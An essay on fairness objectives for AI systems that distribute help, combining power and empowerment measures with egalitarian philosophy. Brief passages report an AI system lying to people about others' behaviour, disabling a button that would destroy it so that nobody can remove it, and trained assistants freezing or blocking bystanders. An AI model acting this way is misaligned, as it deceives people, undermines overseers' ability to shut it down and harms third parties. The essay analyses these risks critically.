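Because individual power takes people's mistakes into account, offering more options can reduce it. Suppose each of a person's options fulfils a different goal, and β measures how reliably they pick the one they want. Heitzig and Potham show that the person's power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 if β = 3 and ζ = 2. With 19 options, the person picks correctly 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100, they pick correctly only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits of power, although their empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

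### Sharing power among people

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone in the population, and ξ > 0 controls how much priority goes to people with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 1. If they have 5 bits and 1 bit, the sum is 1/32 + 1/2, so P ≈ 0.91. The equal distribution ranks higher even though it totals 4 bits rather than 6. P would stay below 1 however much power the first person gained, as long as the second had only 1 bit.

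The aggregate only approximates maximin. With ξ = 1, it ranks (1.9, 5) above (2, 2), because a large gain for one person outweighs a small loss for the other. As ξ increases, the ranking gets closer to maximin. The aggregate also doesn't penalize gaps between people as such, since each person's term depends only on their own power.

Several of the axioms also appear in the general rules for distributing a currency. P must treat people alike and rise with each person's power, and its ranking of two situations must not depend on people whose power is the same in both. Delay invariance also applies, as does additivity when there is only one person. Two further conditions are more distinctive.

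One axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, is that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. The other axiom has two versions. Under inequality aversion, P rises if power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their ranking. Under limited trade-off, no gain to one person can outweigh a large enough loss to an equally powerful person. Either version, together with the other axioms, gives the formula.

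Disempowerment focus can penalize adding a person to the population. If two people have 2 bits each, adding a third with 2 bits lowers P from 1 to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings. A designer can avoid this particular problem by comparing policies over a fixed list of people.

If the number of goals a person can attain is proportional to their functioning, allocating the 1,260 hours to maximise P gives Ben more help than the others, but not always enough to equalise functioning.

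| ξ | Hours for Ana, Cleo and Dev | Hours for Ben | Ben's functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 315 each | 315 | 157.5 |
| 1 | 285 each | 404 | 202 |
| 3 | 269 each | 453 | 226 |
| Very large | 252 each | 504 | 252 |

The hours for ξ = 1 are the same as those that moderately cautious buyers chose in the hypothetical insurance example, because both formulas minimise the sum of 1/functioning. A designer who sets ξ therefore makes much the same judgement as one who estimates how cautious the buyers would be. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter, and data about what people can do would not settle its value.

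### A person's last bit of choice

Heitzig and Potham want strong inequality aversion because they worry mainly that AI systems will disempower people. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so each can choose between two goals. The sum in the formula is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the first person drops to 0 bits, their term alone is 1, so no gain to the second person can bring the sum back down to 1 and make up for the loss.

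Their Corollary 4.1 generalises this. Taking away a person's last bit cannot be worth it for the sake of k others who also start with 1 bit each, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Heitzig and Potham connect the idea with minimal individual rights, but the protection depends on how many people stand to gain. With ξ = 1, it holds against one other person, but two others could outweigh the loss if each rose above 2 bits, meaning each could attain more than four goals. Setting ξ = 2 protects each of the four people in the example against the other three. Protection against a million others requires ξ of about 20, which makes the aggregate almost the same as maximin. Sen's objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority then applies.

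The designer must therefore accept either that a large enough group can outweigh anyone's last bit of choice or that the system will largely ignore losses to better-off people. A separate constraint against pushing anyone below 1 bit would avoid this tradeoff, but it would not determine what to do when every available action violates it.

### What the system would do with resources and beliefs

The complete objective also gives less weight to the distant future and penalises both risk and an uneven spread of power over time. The system is more likely to take actions that score higher, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure may have left out something important about power.

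Heitzig and Potham expect a system with this objective to divide a resource equally between two people who get the same power from the same amount. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, and make an exception for resources that do little good until someone has a lot of them. Suppose a person needs 300 hours of help a month to leave the house at all, being able to leave is worth 1 bit of power, and the system has 300 hours for two people. An even split leaves both with 0 bits, so with ξ = 1 the aggregate is −1. Giving one person all 300 hours raises it to −0.58. This seems reasonable for one month, but over several months a fair system would alternate between them. The objective gives the system some reason to do so if its horizon is long enough, though it penalizes low aggregate power at a given time, not one person's low power over a lifetime. Heitzig and Potham describe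 an alternative that would address this directly by calculating each person's lifetime power before combining the results across people.

They also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose a park stays usable only if most visitors pick up litter, and each visitor would stop if they knew that the others had stopped. The system could keep the park usable by telling everyone that the others still pick up litter. P would rise because everyone could attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. This would discourage such lies, but the penalty is needed because the objective gives no weight to people's understanding of their situation for its own sake. People misled about their neighbours are also less able to take part in the public reasoning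 that Sen wants.

### What has been tested

An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), included a small experiment in a simulated grid. A locked door blocked a person's way, and only a robot could fetch the key. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and the list of possible goals contained every open square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to collect the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about a person's actual goal. The experiment involved only one person, so it did not test the aggregate as a way of sharing power.

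In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham said that a companion paper would develop ways to estimate the measures at scale and test the approach empirically. The November 2026 paper by Heitzig, Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak builds on the theory but mentions no such test.

The best evidence on how a system affects people when it increases one person's control in a shared space comes from experiments with empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each pursued their own goals. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment from how much their next move affected where they would be three steps later,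 if everybody otherwise moved at random.

The bystander counted as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. The table shows how often this happened across the 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
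| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because this did not help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the assistant that estimated empowerment had less reason to because its estimate already assumed that bystanders moved at random.

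Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% is compatible with an assistant that helps bystanders about as often as it harms them. The random assistant is also a debatable baseline, because it might free a trapped bystander by accident, and an assistant that does nothing for the bystander would then count as causing a loss. The difference between the two objectives was large and statistically significant for the assistants that could move any box, so at least for them it is stronger evidence. It shows that the harm depends on what the assistant maximises and not just on how crowded the space is.

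The most direct remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In an experiment with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues report that the user's loss was statistically significant but do not give its size, so it is hard to judge whether the bystander's gain justified it.

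An equally weighted sum is also a weak test of an egalitarian objective. It ranks an outcome where one person has 5 bits of power and another has 1 above an outcome where each has 2, while Heitzig and Potham's aggregate ranks them the other way. A system that used P would give more weight to whichever person had less power, so it would protect a trapped bystander more strongly than a sum does. It would protect a trapped user in the same way, so it would not always favour the bystander.

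### How close this comes to Sen's capability

Individual power has several features that Sen wanted. It measures what a person could attain if they tried, so it distinguishes a person who is fasting from one who is starving. It allows for differences in what people can do with the same resources, because an accurate world model would reflect that Ben needs more help than Ana to reach the same places. Cleo's expensive taste gives her no extra claim to help unless it affects which goals she can attain.

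It also partly meets Pettit's requirement that a person's capability should not depend on someone else's favour. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the system commits itself to a course of action when it can, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. But in another, it usually disables a button that would destroy it and leaves only a pause button working, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. Ben's power would then depend on a system that nobody could remove.

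The measure differs most from Sen's approach in its neutrality, which gives all goals equal weight. Being able to see a doctor adds no more to a person's power than being able to reach a particular bench, whereas Sen holds that some functionings matter more than others. Equal weights still require a judgement about what matters, because the result depends on how the list divides goals. Suppose Ben can take part in eight community activities and reach two places, while Ana can take part in four activities and reach four places. Ben has more power if each activity and each place counts as one goal, but Ana has more if the list divides each place into three goals.

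| How the list divides places | Goals Ben can attain | Goals Ana can attain | Who has more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal for each place | 10 | 8 | Ben |
| Separate goals for morning and afternoon | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Separate goals for four times of day | 16 | 20 | Ana |

Ben's and Ana's lives are the same in every row. Dividing each place into four goals has the same effect as giving places four times as much weight. The C for a single goal is a probability and means the same for everybody, which Heitzig and Potham rightly count as an advantage over utility. But comparing two people's power also requires a list of goals that favours neither of them.

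Heitzig and Potham recognise that how goals are divided can distort the measure. They suggest making every state in the world model a possible goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. If the model tracks seven lights in detail, each arrangement of them becomes a goal, which brings back the problem with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is, and a world model has no information about which of these distinctions matters unless somebody has supplied it.

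Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the system learn which goals each person is likely to have and give those goals more weight. This would make the system more useful, but adaptive preferences would again affect the measure. Suppose Ana can attain six of eight possible goals and Dev can attain only two. With equal weights, she has 2.6 bits and he has 1. Then suppose the system learns that Ana is equally likely to want any of the eight, but that Dev wants one of his two attainable goals 90% of the time. The weighted chance of attaining a goal is 75% for Ana and 90% for Dev, so he now appears to be better off.

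A similar problem arises if a system estimates power from records of what people do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that logs can be used to measure how often people attain the goals they pursue, but not how they would fare with goals they do not pursue. Dev would have a high recorded success rate because he attempts so little. The system has to estimate the rest using its world model and its model of Dev's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to wishful thinking. This is a particular concern for an egalitarian system, because overestimating what Dev can do would reduce his share of help.

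An alternative is to start from a list of the capabilities that matter. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari use the capability approach to model how AI systems can benefit and assist people and what moral failures can occur. Heitzig and Potham object that this account requires a hard-to-compile list of fundamental capabilities and a deep understanding of what events mean to people. They say their own measure relies mostly on the structure of the world model: its states, the available actions and the probabilities of what follows.

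The objection identifies a real problem, but the table of Ben's and Ana's goals shows that Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same problem. It also needs weights, which depend on how goals or states are divided, and the people affected are unlikely to notice them. They could at least dispute a published list of capabilities. A designer could combine the approaches by letting the public choose the goals and weights, and using C to estimate each person's chance of attaining those goals.

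The formula for individual power would still need to change. Suppose Ben has a 50% chance of being able to see a doctor and a 50% chance of being able to visit friends. With ζ = 2, the sum for these goals is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the chances became 10% for the doctor and 90% for friends, the sum would rise to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Under reliability preference, this change is a gain in power, although Ben can now hardly ever see a doctor. Nussbaum would reject this trade-off between central capabilities. To respect her view, the designer would have to set a minimum chance for each item on the list before calculating the sum.

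## Opportunity: equal options and the line between choice and luck

Individual power counts a goal even if the person will never want it. Arneson objects to Sen's capabilities on similar grounds. He agrees with Sen that what people can do with their goods matters more than the goods themselves, but he doubts that every ability matters. Being able to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk is worth nothing to him, because he expects never to want either. He instead proposes equal opportunity for welfare, in which the value of people's options depends on the welfare they offer.

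Arneson asks for equal opportunity rather than equal welfare because he thinks people should bear the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. In one example, two people with the same tastes and resources gamble for high stakes, and one ends up rich and the other poor. In another, one person looks after their own interests while the other works to save the whales and gets less of what they want for themselves. Arneson sees no reason to even out the results in either case, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

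This argument works as well for resources as for welfare. Arneson therefore complains that Dworkin compared a resource theory in which people are responsible for their choices with a welfare theory in which they are not.

### Equivalent decision trees

Arneson defines an opportunity as a chance of getting a good if one seeks it. To compare two people's opportunities, he imagines them at the start of adulthood and draws a decision tree for each. Every action has possible outcomes with known probabilities, and every outcome leads to further choices, until the tree contains all the complete lives the person might lead. He then works out the expected welfare of each life, including how the person feels about facing those choices. Two people have equal opportunity if their best options have the same expected welfare, their second-best options do too, and so on.

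Suppose Rosa and Sam each have three plans open to them at 18:

| Plan | Rosa | Sam | Expected welfare for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Apprenticeship: 80% chance of 100, 20% chance of 50 | University: 50% chance of 120, 50% chance of 60 | 90 |
| Second-best | Shop work: 70 for certain | Family farm: 70 for certain | 70 |
| Worst | Drifting: 40 for certain | Drifting: 40 for certain | 40 |

Their options are different but equivalent. If drifting left Sam with 10, the options would no longer be equivalent, even though Sam could avoid drifting. In a postscript written in 1995, Arneson restated the idea so that only the most prudent plan counts. Under that version, the same foolish decision could hurt Sam far more than Rosa without making their opportunities unequal.

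Equivalent trees are not enough if some people have trouble finding their way through them. Suppose that picking the best plan requires a calculation that Rosa gets right 90% of the time and Sam 50%, and that each drifts after getting it wrong. Rosa can then expect 85 units of welfare and Sam only 65. Arneson therefore requires options to be *effectively* equivalent, which they are in any of these cases:

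- The options are equivalent, and people are equally able to find them, choose among them and carry out their choice.
- The options differ by exactly enough to make up for differences in those abilities.
- The options are equivalent, and people are themselves responsible for any differences in ability.

A planner could bring Sam up to 85 by making his best plan worth 130 instead of 90, or by making drifting worth 80 instead of 40. Most of Arneson's examples are of the second kind. Guardrails at cliff edges do nothing for careful walkers but keep some careless ones from falling, and compulsory pensions help people who would not have saved for retirement.

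A system that hands out help can create this problem through its procedures. If Dev can't follow the application form, or doesn't know he may apply, he lacks Ana's opportunity even though the same rules apply to both. The third case is the hardest to identify because people's prudence comes partly from natural endowment and partly from work on their own character, and Arneson concedes that the two are hard to separate.

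### Equal opportunity for the four people

Cleo could have kept an ordinary taste, so her conversion rate counts as 1 when the system measures her opportunity for welfare. If w is the level that everyone could have reached, then

w (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) = 3.5w = 1,260, so w = 360

| Person | Hours | Opportunity for welfare | Actual welfare | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
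| Ben | 360 | 360 | 360 | 180 |
| Cleo | 360 | 360 | 180 | 360 |
| Dev | 180 | 360 | 360 | 180 |

Cleo alone now loses welfare because of her taste, and the others have as much welfare as if she had never acquired it. Dev still gets half as many hours as Ana, although he did not choose his deprivation. If the system corrects his preferences to account for his deprivation, his rate is also 1 and everyone gets 315 hours, as they did when the system divided the hours equally.

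The two theories agree here because the system has disregarded every difference in the rates, treating Cleo's rate as her own doing and Dev's as a distortion. They would disagree again if someone were born with an expensive taste.

Ben gets nothing extra for his impairment in either case, because under a measure of opportunity for welfare the good luck of his cheerful temperament cancels the bad luck of his impairment.

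### Cohen's access to advantage

Cohen argues that moving from equality of welfare to equality of opportunity for welfare still gives Tiny Tim, who is disabled but happy, no claim to a wheelchair. He needs so little to be happy that he has abundant opportunity for happiness as well as actual happiness. Cohen thinks Tiny Tim should have the wheelchair, though egalitarians might first help able-bodied people in much greater misery.

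In his 1995 postscript, Arneson answers that the example counts against subjective theories of welfare, not against equal opportunity. If a good life requires certain things regardless of a person's attitudes, Tim may lack some of them. This answer works only if being able to move around is one of those things, since correcting people's preferences does nothing for someone as cheerful as Tim or Ben.

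To show that resources are not enough either, Cohen adds that the man who needs an expensive medicine to prevent pain after moving his arms also has paralysed legs. Cohen distinguishes what is difficult from what is costly. He would find it difficult to carry someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle, but not costly, because he loves that kind of challenge. Writing a £500 cheque would be costly but not difficult. Moving his arms is likewise not difficult for the man, but it is costly because of the pain that follows.

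Under a theory that compensates only for missing capacities, he would get his wheelchair but not his medicine. If only opportunity for welfare counted, he would get the medicine, but might not get the wheelchair if he were as cheerful as Tim. The case is medically unrealistic, but arthritis makes movement both difficult and painful, and Cohen finds it incoherent for an egalitarian to help only with the difficulty.

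Dworkin's hypothetical insurance might cover the medicine, since most people would insure against severe pain. But they would insure because of how pain feels, so what the insurance covers would depend on welfare, through the buyers' preferences. The example counts against the claim that welfare is irrelevant to what people owe each other, though it does not refute Dworkin's procedure.

Cohen concludes that egalitarians should equalise access to advantage, where advantage includes both resources and welfare. He prefers "access" to "opportunity" because a weak person may have the same opportunities as a strong person but lack the capacity to use them. In his view, people have a claim to compensation for disadvantages they could not have avoided. If they can now overcome such a disadvantage, they can ask for help doing so, but they can ask for compensation instead only if overcoming it would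 cost more than compensating them.

Cohen has no formula for combining the parts of advantage, and regrets their "unlovely heterogeneity". As an illustration, suppose the system averages each person's opportunity for welfare and their functioning, with Dev's preferences corrected. Ben's rate is then 3/4 and everyone else's is 1, so he gets about 388 hours and the others get about 291 each. The equal weights are arbitrary, and more weight on functioning would give Ben more hours.

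### Tastes that are nobody's fault, and Jude's

Prices are another source of luck. In Cohen's example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, so Paul's life is much less pleasant. This passes Dworkin's envy test, because Paul could afford to go fishing too. But Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. Neither Dworkin nor Cohen would pay for Louis's claret and plovers' eggs, Dworkin because the taste is expensive and Cohen because Louis chose to develop it.

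Cohen also objects to Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare. In his example, Jude has very modest desires until he reads Hemingway and cultivates a love of bullfights. He then needs more money to reach an average level of welfare, though still less than other people need. Jude would stay poor under equal opportunity for welfare, because he could have kept his modest desires. Cohen sees nothing unfair in giving him enough to travel to Spain, since he would still have fewer resources than other people and no more welfare than they have.

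Dev could be in Jude's position. Suppose the system accepts his rate of 2 without question and gives him 180 hours, and he then deliberately learns to want more from life. If his rate falls to 1.5, his welfare drops from 360 to 270. He would need 240 hours to get back to 360, which is still fewer than anyone else has. A system that classed his new ambitions as a voluntary expensive taste would refuse him the extra 60 hours, which would penalise him for recovering from deprivation.

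Arneson can avoid this result for Dev because he says that when careful reflection changes people's values, satisfying the new values counts for more than satisfying the old ones. Dev's earlier contentment was then worth less than it seemed. This reply does not work in Jude's case unless he would want bullfighting after ideal reflection. Even so, Cohen is uneasy about winning the argument this way, because it depends on the mixture of goods in "advantage", which he already finds suspect.

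### Free will and degrees of choice

If nobody is ever responsible for their choices, Cleo is no more responsible for her taste than Ben is for his impairment. Arneson accepts that equal opportunity for welfare requires the same distribution as equal welfare if hard determinism is true, meaning that our choices have causes that leave no room for responsibility. At Dev's original rate, Cleo's share would then rise from 360 hours to 560, so who gets those 200 hours of help would depend on a dispute in metaphysics.

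Cohen says that if egalitarians have to deal with the problem of free will, that is "just tough luck" and no reason to abandon the argument. He adds that they don't need a sharp line between choice and its absence. A choice can be more or less genuine depending on, for example, how much the person knew, and the more genuine it is, the weaker the person's claim to compensation.

The system could apply this to Cleo by compensating her for part of her extra need. Without her taste she would need one hour for each unit of welfare, and with it she needs two. If she is half responsible for the taste, the system could count her as needing an hour and a half. Cleo would then get 472.5 hours, Ana and Ben 315 each and Dev 157.5. Using degrees of responsibility makes the result depend less on a yes-or-no judgement, but nobody has a way of measuring them. A designer who chose one half would be making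 a judgement about Cleo that no fact about her brain or history would confirm.

Luck also affects what happens after a choice. In 1989, Arneson wrote that when people have equal opportunity, any remaining inequality is within their control. In his postscript, he calls this obviously false. Even if Smith and Jones have equal prospects and are equally prudent, lightning may strike Smith and miss Jones. Arneson also discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Barry in which nurses in a society with rich and poor families secretly shuffle the newborn babies. Every baby has the same prospects before the shuffle, but he thinks the society remains far from just.

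He therefore considers a strict version, under which people who behave with reasonable prudence must actually end up equally well off. Smith's misfortune violates this version, but so does the unequal result of a bet between two willing gamblers with equal prospects. Dworkin's distinction between brute luck and option luck separates the cases. The lightning is brute luck because Smith could not reasonably have avoided it, while the bet is option luck because each gambler could have declined it. Most risks are harder to classify. Someone who takes the only job in town, at a dangerous mine, has accepted a risk but had little chance to avoid it.

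### Tastes that people do not regret

Dworkin would compensate people for a craving if they wish they did not have it. Cohen thinks this test picks out the wrong people. Addicts who have never considered whether they want their addiction need help as much as those who have. A lover of rare music may be glad of the taste and regret only that concerts are expensive. Cohen also suspects that Dworkin would be less sympathetic to someone who cultivated a frustrating taste after a wise teacher warned against it, which suggests that choice is what matters.

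Scanlon's example of the guilt-inducing religion is harder for Cohen. Most believers acquire their religion through upbringing, so their guilt does not reflect a choice, yet compensating them for it seems odd. Cohen responds by adding that people have a claim to compensation only for unchosen disadvantages that they would choose to be without. Believers who think they ought to feel guilty don't meet this added condition because they would not choose to lose the guilt. Lovers of Alban Berg's music do meet it, since they would choose to keep the music and lose the expense.

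Under this condition, some of a religion's burdens may justify help while others do not. A believer who must build a monument may have a claim to help with the cost if stone happens to be expensive, but not if the religion demands the monument *because* it is expensive.

None of this helped Cleo, who chose her taste. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), by Knight, describes how Cohen later changed his mind and distinguished tastes that express a judgement about what is valuable from "brute" tastes, which do not. He would now compensate people for judgement-based tastes even if they chose to develop them, because it is unreasonable to expect people not to. If Cleo spent years learning to appreciate opera because she judged it valuable, her rate of 1/2 would count and she would get 560 hours. If she merely trained her palate to prefer a more expensive wine, she would get 360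 hours.

Knight finds no morally relevant difference between the two kinds of taste. Cleo may have had a good reason to train her palate, and some people judge wine as seriously as others judge opera. Knight prefers to ask whether judging something valuable might reduce a person's responsibility for pursuing it. That would fit Cohen's idea of degrees, but it brings back the problem of measuring them.

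### Harshness and insult

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) groups Arneson, Cohen and Dworkin as luck egalitarians, who think the aim of equality is to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She argues that such theories fail to treat people with equal respect.

Anderson's first complaint is that luck egalitarians are too harsh to people whose choices turn out badly. Under the strictest theory, by the philosopher Eric Rakowski, justice does not require anyone to give medical care to an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. The same reasoning would deny disaster relief to people who build near the San Andreas fault and public medical care to firefighters injured at work. Anderson says that Arneson, too, would deny special accommodation to people disabled through their own fault. A post office could then admit the guide dogs of people born blind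 but turn away the dog of a driver who lost his sight in a crash he caused.

Most luck egalitarians would soften these results by requiring people to buy insurance for their own good. Anderson objects that the state would then be telling citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives.

Anderson grants that some versions of the theory escape some of her counterexamples, though she thinks none escapes them all. Arneson and Cohen both regard equality as one value among several, so they can say that common humanity requires treating the driver even if equality does not. Cohen can add that a moment's carelessness is far from a fully informed choice to risk death. Compulsory insurance can also be justified without insulting anyone, because other people can fairly ask the driver to contribute beforehand if they will rescue him anyway.

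Unpaid carers are a better example for Anderson. People who give up earnings to look after children or sick relatives often know how much income they will lose, so by Arneson's reasoning they resemble the person who saves the whales. But everybody depends on such care at some time, and Anderson points out that women do most of it. Cohen can reply that his egalitarianism opposes exploitation as well as brute luck, and that a society takes unfair advantage of carers if it relies on their work and leaves them poor. This seems right, but the complaint is then about how other people treat carers rather than where the line falls between choice and luck.

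Anderson's second complaint is that the help itself is insulting. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends a letter with each payment. The Board tells the untalented that other people do not value what little they have to offer, and tells the ugly it is sorry that nobody wants to marry them. She says that keeping the letters secret would not help, because the reasons for the payments would still express pity.

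A letter to Ben need not be like this. The reply to Pogge applies here too, since recording that Ben needs extra hours is not a judgement on his worth. The objection is stronger when the currency covers more of a person's life. A system that equalised every kind of advantage, including friendship and attractiveness, would have to score people on each one.

Judging responsibility is also intrusive. Anderson describes a soldier who took up smoking in the army and later developed lung cancer. To decide whether to pay for his treatment, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted, given the stress of combat and pressure from his comrades. People would also have an incentive to appear helpless. Arneson's allowance for differences in prudence makes the inquiry more personal, because officials must judge how much self-control each person was capable of.

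Arneson concedes that real agencies know far too little to do this, and that people have reason not to trust them with the information. He would accept a resource measure as a rough proxy. An AI system with access to Cleo's messages and purchases might know much more about how she formed her taste. With that knowledge it would make fewer mistakes. But Anderson objects to the judging itself, and a more thorough investigation is more intrusive.

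### Arneson's later view

By 1995, Arneson was no longer sure that justice required equality. In his postscript, he considered it plausible that institutions should maximise people's well-being, with extra weight for gains to the badly off and the more deserving. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), his reply to Anderson, defends an unusual, prioritarian version of luck egalitarianism rather than luck egalitarianism in general. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they do not object to gaps between people as such.

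A view that gives less weight to a person's claim when he is at fault can still treat a reckless driver decently. Suppose his fault halves the weight of his claim. Saving his life will still outweigh a small convenience for a careful person, because the driver stands to lose so much.

It also changes how much depends on Cleo's choice. Suppose a system gives each person a weight aᵢ, lower if they are responsible for being badly off, and divides the hours to minimise the sum of aᵢ/wᵢ, where wᵢ is their actual welfare. With Dev's original rate and a weight of 1 for everyone, Cleo gets 432 hours, Ana and Ben 306 each and Dev 216. If Cleo's weight falls to 1/2, she gets 340, the same as Ana and Ben, and Dev gets 240. Her share changes by 92 hours, compared with 200 when she had to be classed as either fully responsible or not responsible. A mistake about her responsibility would do less damage,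 though someone would still have to judge how responsible she is.

### Equality as a relation

Anderson would drop the inquiry into responsibility altogether. She thinks egalitarian movements have mainly opposed hierarchies, in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, rather than bad luck. She calls her view democratic equality. It holds that two people are equal when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and that the distribution of goods matters because it affects whether people can live together on those terms. She would guarantee every law-abiding citizen lifelong access to the social conditions of freedom, whatever mistakes they have made.

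This kind of equality does not fit the general form W(m₁, …, mₙ). Suppose two towns divide their hours identically. In one, residents receive help as a right and can challenge the system's decisions. In the other, they must plead with an official who can cut them off. If m₁, …, mₙ measure only hours, the objective ranks the towns equally, but Anderson would not. A designer who agrees with her would have to constrain how the system deals with people, for instance by requiring it to give reasons and allow appeals.

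Luck egalitarians can answer that good relations do not settle how to divide everything. Even if Paul and Fred respect each other completely, Paul may think it unfair that his hobby is the expensive one. Anderson would leave such goods to individual responsibility. That is a defensible limit on what citizens owe one another, but it does not show that Paul's complaint is mistaken.

A designer could give priority to her guarantee without rejecting the complaint. Suppose the guarantee were 200 units of functioning for each person, as in the example of Nussbaum's minimum. The system would provide that first, and whether Cleo chose her taste could affect only how it divides the remaining 260 hours.

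## Estimating opportunity from data

Nobody could draw one of Arneson's decision trees for every person a system serves. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), Roemer proposed a method that needs only facts about groups. Officials don't have to judge anyone's character, so the method avoids much of the intrusive inquiry that Anderson objects to.

Roemer divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, which the person cannot control, and effort, which the person can.

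1. Choose a list of circumstances, such as sex and parents' education, and sort people into types. People of the same type share all the listed circumstances.
2. Rank the people within each type by effort.
3. At each rank, find the type with the worst outcome. Choose the policy that makes the average of these worst outcomes as high as possible.

Suppose children whose parents left school early study for 2, 4 or 6 hours a week, and children of graduates study for 6, 8 or 10. A child who studies for 6 hours is among the hardest workers in the first type but among the least hard-working in the second. Roemer compares ranks within each type rather than hours because nobody chooses the range of effort that is usual in their type, so that range is a circumstance.

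If vₜ(q, π) is the outcome under policy π for the person at rank q of type t, the rule is:

choose the policy π that maximises ∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(q, π) dq

With three equally common ranks, the integral is an average of three numbers. In the table, people of type 1 have parents who left school early, and people of type 2 have graduate parents. Policy A gives no extra help, policy B taxes type 2 to fund tutoring for type 1, and policy C uses steep taxes to guarantee everyone at least 20.

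| Policy | Type 1 at low, middle and high effort | Type 2 at low, middle and high effort | Roemer's score | Lowest individual outcome | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 30, 40, 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 18, 24, 30 | 24, 33, 42 | 24 | 18 | 28.5 |
| C | 20, 21, 22 | 21, 30, 36 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

Type 1 does worse at every rank, so each policy's score is type 1's average across the ranks. Policy B scores highest, at (18 + 24 + 30)/3 = 24. A planner who maximised the overall average would choose A, and one who applied maximin to individuals would choose C. C scores lower than B under Roemer's rule because it gives the least hard-working people of type 1 only 2 more, while the hardest-working get 8 less.

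Researchers can rarely observe effort, so they usually assume that more effort brings a better outcome within a type, and rank the people in each type by outcome instead. They therefore attribute to effort every influence on the outcome that they haven't listed as a circumstance. If lightning strikes Smith, for example, he falls to the bottom of his type, and they attribute his loss to low effort.

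### How researchers measure unequal opportunity

*The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) describes a simpler measure, which most empirical work uses. Researchers predict each person's outcome from their circumstances, then calculate the inequality among the predictions, often with the Gini coefficient. The prediction for a type is its average outcome, so this measure ignores differences between ranks within a type. If one type has outcomes of 10, 20 and 30 and another has 19, 20 and 21, both average 20, so measured inequality of opportunity is zero. Roemer's rule compares people at the same rank, so it still counts the person with 10 as worse off than the person with 19.

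Suppose four workers earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each represents thousands of similar people. The workers earning 10 and 30 have parents who left school early, and the other two have graduate parents. Each worker's predicted earnings are the average for their type, which is 20 for the first type and 30 for the second. The differences between all pairs of workers add up to 100 for actual earnings and 40 for predicted earnings, so parents' schooling accounts for 40% of the inequality.

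Now suppose only the worker earning 10 grew up in a poor region. A model that also uses region predicts 10 for that worker and 30 for the other three, and the figure rises to 60%. An analyst without data on region would attribute those 20 percentage points to effort. Leaving out circumstances therefore biases the estimate downwards, and Brunori and colleagues treat such estimates as lower bounds.

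Including too many circumstances biases the estimate upwards. If the sample contained just four workers, sorting them by whether they were born in an odd or even month might put those earning 10 and 20 together. The averages would be 15 and 35, and month of birth would seem to explain 80% of the inequality. Larger samples help only if the types are large too. Ten circumstances with three possible values each define 59,049 types, but the largest national sample that Brunori and colleagues used has 21,070 people. Many types would have only one member, whose income would be the type's average, so the estimate would count all of that person's effort and luck as circumstance.

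### Trees and forests

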